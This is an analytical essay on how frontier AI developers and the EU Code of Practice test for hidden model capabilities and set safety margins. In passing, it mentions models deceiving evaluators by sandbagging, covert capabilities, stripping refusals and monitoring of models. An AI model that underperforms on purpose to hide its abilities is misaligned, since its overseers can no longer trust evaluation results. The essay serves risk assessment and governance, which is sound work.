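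The next test came after a fourfold increase, so the buffer left a factor of 1.5 to spare. Anthropic's current policy gives ninefold growth in a year as an example of normal progress. At that rate, a factor of 1.5 would be used up in about ten weeks. That margin was also small compared with what elicitation can add, since Davidson and colleagues found that some techniques helped as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would.

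Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024. In a review of the policy's first year, it admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish a sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The company thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

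The new rule required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and other elicitation. Anthropic lengthened the interval because the three-month deadline had made teams rush. It also dropped a requirement to use 1% of compute for elicitation. Instead, evaluators had to match the effort they expected from attackers and informally forecast how much the scores would rise with further work.

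The second series of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was less exact but arguably covered latent capabilities better. Evaluators had to assume that attackers might steal the weights or get around the safeguards. They therefore had to test models without safety training and consider what a realistic attacker could add with scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompts.

### What Anthropic requires now

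Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It contains no elicitation method, numerical buffer or effective-compute trigger.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The policy does not define "significantly", so the company has to judge when a new analysis is due.

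Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry now cover attackers who alter a model's weights. Under them, if a model could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, its developer should make a strong case that such a team could not do so even with stolen or modified weights. Making that case would be hard without fine-tuning the model. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

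*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, defends the rewrite on the whole, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. That is a good argument for dropping the sixfold buffer, which Anthropic could not measure, but a weaker one for dropping the elicitation rule, because Anthropic can test a model without its safety training and still does in some evaluations. Outsiders can no longer point to a rule in the policy that requires such testing.

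Anthropic allows for future progress in its threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. If normal progress were ninefold a year, doubling the rate would make it 81-fold. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. A day earlier, the company had published an assessment that concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered a single model, while the filing concerned where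 the company's research is heading. Declaring the threshold met before any model had visibly crossed it has an effect similar to that of a safety margin.

Outsiders had already questioned whether Anthropic was early enough. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR had access to extensive private data, so the disagreement came as much from how to interpret the evidence as from a lack of it.

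### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a more specific elicitation rule. Evaluators try to approximate everything that the attacker they have in mind could get out of a model, using its most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses. They should also adapt their effort to the access attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. The gpt-oss study was based on this rule.

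For a closed model, the framework doesn't make fine-tuning of this kind a standard requirement, which is reasonable only while the weights are secure.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no numerical safety margin. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review on the website AI Lab Watch, points out that the framework treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI says it will include this uncertainty in its judgement, but does not specify how many points or how much extra effort to allow for.

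OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled. The 2025 version covers every new frontier model OpenAI plans to release, along with unexpectedly large jumps in smaller updates. It can also cover changes in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it or publishing its weights. This is a better trigger than compute alone for latent capabilities. An elicitation technique invented elsewhere can also help attackers get more out of an unchanged model, but the framework does not list this as an example.

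In August 2026, after a few days of tests on an unfinished model called Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI tightened its security at once instead of waiting for proof that Astra had reached this level. This amounts to a safety margin, but it depends on how readily the company's experts say they are unsure.

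Google DeepMind builds its margin into the timing of its tests. In its first framework, from May 2024, it aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The 2025 versions replaced this with regular testing and "early warning" evaluations. Each evaluation has an alert threshold, set low enough to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The company can lower the threshold or test more often if progress speeds up.

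Those versions also called for evaluators to give the model suitable scaffolding and "other augmentations", so that the tests would cover something close to the systems people would build with it. Fine-tuning was allowed as an augmentation but not required. Testing for likely products is also a weaker standard than testing for likely attacks, since an attacker may do things to a model that no product developer would.

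Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April, added "tracked capability levels" in some areas alongside the existing critical ones. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, which also leaves some room for error. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new levels but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

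Many other companies have promised less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared 12 company policies and found that seven covered capability elicitation and nine specified how often to test.

### What system cards disclose

Developers set out what they intend to do in a framework and report what they did in a system card, which is published with a new model. To work out how much further an attacker might get than the evaluators did, a reader needs to know whether the evaluators removed the model's refusals, how many tokens and attempts they allowed, whether they fine-tuned the model for the task, and who else tested it.

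In one test reported in Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, a "helpful-only" version of the model, which had not been trained to refuse, remained well below the ability needed to run an influence campaign by itself. The finished model refused to try, so only the helpful-only result is evidence about latent capability. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 also reports testing a helpful-only version.

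The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers one model in two forms. Fable, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards in Mythos and gave it only to a small number of trusted partners. Testing Mythos therefore shows what a Fable user might be able to do after getting past those safeguards, but not what someone could do by stealing the weights and training them further.

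OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception. Both examined the model's alignment, and AISI also examined how well people could monitor it. These tests are valuable, but they mainly concern the model's behaviour and oversight, rather than the limits of what it can do. Outside testers add most to an estimate of latent capability when they try to get higher scores from the model than the developer did.

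For biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations for the High threshold from those for the Critical threshold. This separation helps because a model far above one threshold may be just below the next, and only its score on the evaluations for the next threshold needs a margin. Readers also need to know the token budget used to get that score. AISI's results on hacking tasks depended so heavily on the budget that nobody could judge a margin without it.

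Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes uncertainty of this kind that a score alone would not show. Among its limitations, it lists that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed elicitation standard is in Europe. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by independent experts, sets out one way to meet those duties. The law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the code as voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must still obey the Act.

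Signatories to the Code agree to use elicitation that is at least state of the art. It must reduce the risk that testers underestimate the model's capabilities or that the model deceives them, for instance by sandbagging. The Code's examples include extra computing time, scaffolding, tools, better prompts and fine-tuning.

The Code requires evaluators to match, at a minimum, both what the relevant attackers could realistically do and the tools and scaffolds that people are expected to use with the model. This is close to Clymer's idea of a bounding adversary, except that evaluators need only equal the attacker. The Code also accepts that some attackers could not draw out everything a model can do. A developer could use this to justify weaker tests by assuming a weak attacker, so how rigorous the tests are depends largely on whether regulators question that assumption.

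The Code also requires a safety margin when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for improvements after the assessment, inadequate elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and possible safeguard failures. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, but a developer that follows the Code properly would have to keep a record of how wrong its earlier estimates were, which would be more useful than a number chosen in advance.

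Signatories choose what triggers lighter tests during development, such as reaching a given amount of training compute. They must update their report to the EU's AI Office when something seriously weakens their case that a model is safe enough, such as more training, new tools or more computing time. For their most capable models, they must generally update the report at least every six months.

On paper, this is more demanding than Anthropic's current policy, and it covers changes in elicitation more fully than OpenAI's framework. The companies' voluntary documents therefore do not cover all their obligations. OpenAI, for example, addresses its legal duties, including those under the AI Act, in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing the rules in August 2026, and would have powers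 to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. It is too early to know how strictly the Commission will interpret "state of the art".

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under the AI Act, most of these duties fall on a model's "provider", usually the company that developed it. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said that, as a rough guide, people who modify somebody else's model become providers if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. Their duties then cover only the modification. If the original model has systemic risk and they can't find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

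Almost all the fine-tuning described so far is far below this level. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million chip-hours on H100s, so a third of that is about 10 million. Nous Research trained the model to reason at length in 71,616 chip-hours on newer chips. Even if each of those chips did the work of three H100s, that would be about 0.7% of the original compute, or about a fiftieth of the guideline.

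Based on Davidson and colleagues' estimate of GPT-4's training cost, someone modifying the model would have to spend about $17 million on computing to become a provider. That is more than 30 times what a typical fine-tuning technique in their survey would have cost.

The guideline is therefore almost useless as a warning that someone has unlocked a dangerous capability, but it was designed to decide who has a provider's legal duties. A much lower limit would impose those duties on many harmless projects, and someone building a weapon would ignore them anyway. Most people who fine-tune a model are adapting it to a language or a business, and they could not run a serious test for biological risks.

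The original developer has to anticipate modifications that take little compute, because the law will rarely treat the people who make them as providers. This works if the developer fine-tunes its own model before releasing the weights, as the Code's elicitation standard suggests it should. If the developer tests only the finished model, nobody may be responsible for finding out what a modification using 1% of the original compute would do.

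### Auditing commitments in the United States

The United States has no federal law that sets an elicitation standard for these models. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These commitments follow from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed in September.

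An auditor could check whether a company followed its own testing rules without checking whether the rules were demanding enough. For Anthropic, an audit of compliance would now mean confirming that Risk Reports came out on time, since its policy has no elicitation rule. Auditors would add much more if they read transcripts, asked for a larger token budget or had another team try to get a higher score from the model.

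Evaluators who work inside a company might be better placed than outsiders to find out what a few more weeks of fine-tuning would add to a model. With access similar to an employee's, they could also test versions that outsiders never see. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, who are meant to have this level of access.

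### Arbitrary margins and worst-case margins

One objection to margins is that developers have no good way to choose them. Anthropic had a precise buffer but abandoned it because the company could not show that its tests met that buffer. If a company picks 5 points because 15 would delay a product, the margin only makes a commercial decision look scientific. Margins will also tend to be too small, because they leave out techniques that have not been thought of yet.

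Leaving out the safety margin amounts to choosing a margin of zero. A developer can estimate a suitable margin from earlier models instead of guessing. In an invented example, a developer retests ten models a year after release and finds that their scores have risen by 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12, 14 and 22 points. A margin of 5 points would have been too small for seven of the ten models, and a margin of 15 points would have been too small for one.

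The model that scored 50 would reach the threshold if it gained 10 points. Three of the ten earlier models gained that much, which suggests a 30% chance. Stronger safeguards that would prevent the harm are worth adding if the expected harm from a model that crosses the threshold without them is more than about 3.3 times their cost. People will disagree about the harm, but they can then debate that instead of whether a margin of 5 or 15 points sounds prudent. Ten models are a small sample, and a new training method could make the record obsolete, so the developer should add an allowance for both.

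The opposite complaint is that margins based on the worst case would block useful models for little benefit. If the danger threshold were 60 points and one past model had gained 40, a developer that always allowed for a 40-point gain would treat every model scoring 20 or more as dangerous. Biologists and security researchers would lose tools they need, while attackers might use another company's open-weight model instead.

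However, crossing a threshold need not prevent a closed model's release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing that it could not rule out Critical ability, but limited access to the model's most advanced hacking skills. OpenAI said it had by then concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level, so the early caution was justified. Anthropic's division of one model into Fable and Mythos is a similar compromise.

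These safeguards still have drawbacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring, introduced partly because of an earlier security incident, adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Legitimate users in restricted fields also have to apply for access or use a weaker product. If the margin were much too wide, developers would apply these safeguards to models that don't need them.

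The argument that attackers could use other models instead is harder to answer. Anthropic's policy addresses it partly through disclosure. The company commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If that comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the Risk Report. Several companies could still use the same excuse, but disclosure makes its use visible.

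The size of the margin matters most for open-weight models, because the choice between 5 and 15 points may decide whether the developer publishes the weights. A wide margin could deprive researchers of a harmless model, but the developer could still publish it a year later if further elicitation found no dangerous capabilities.
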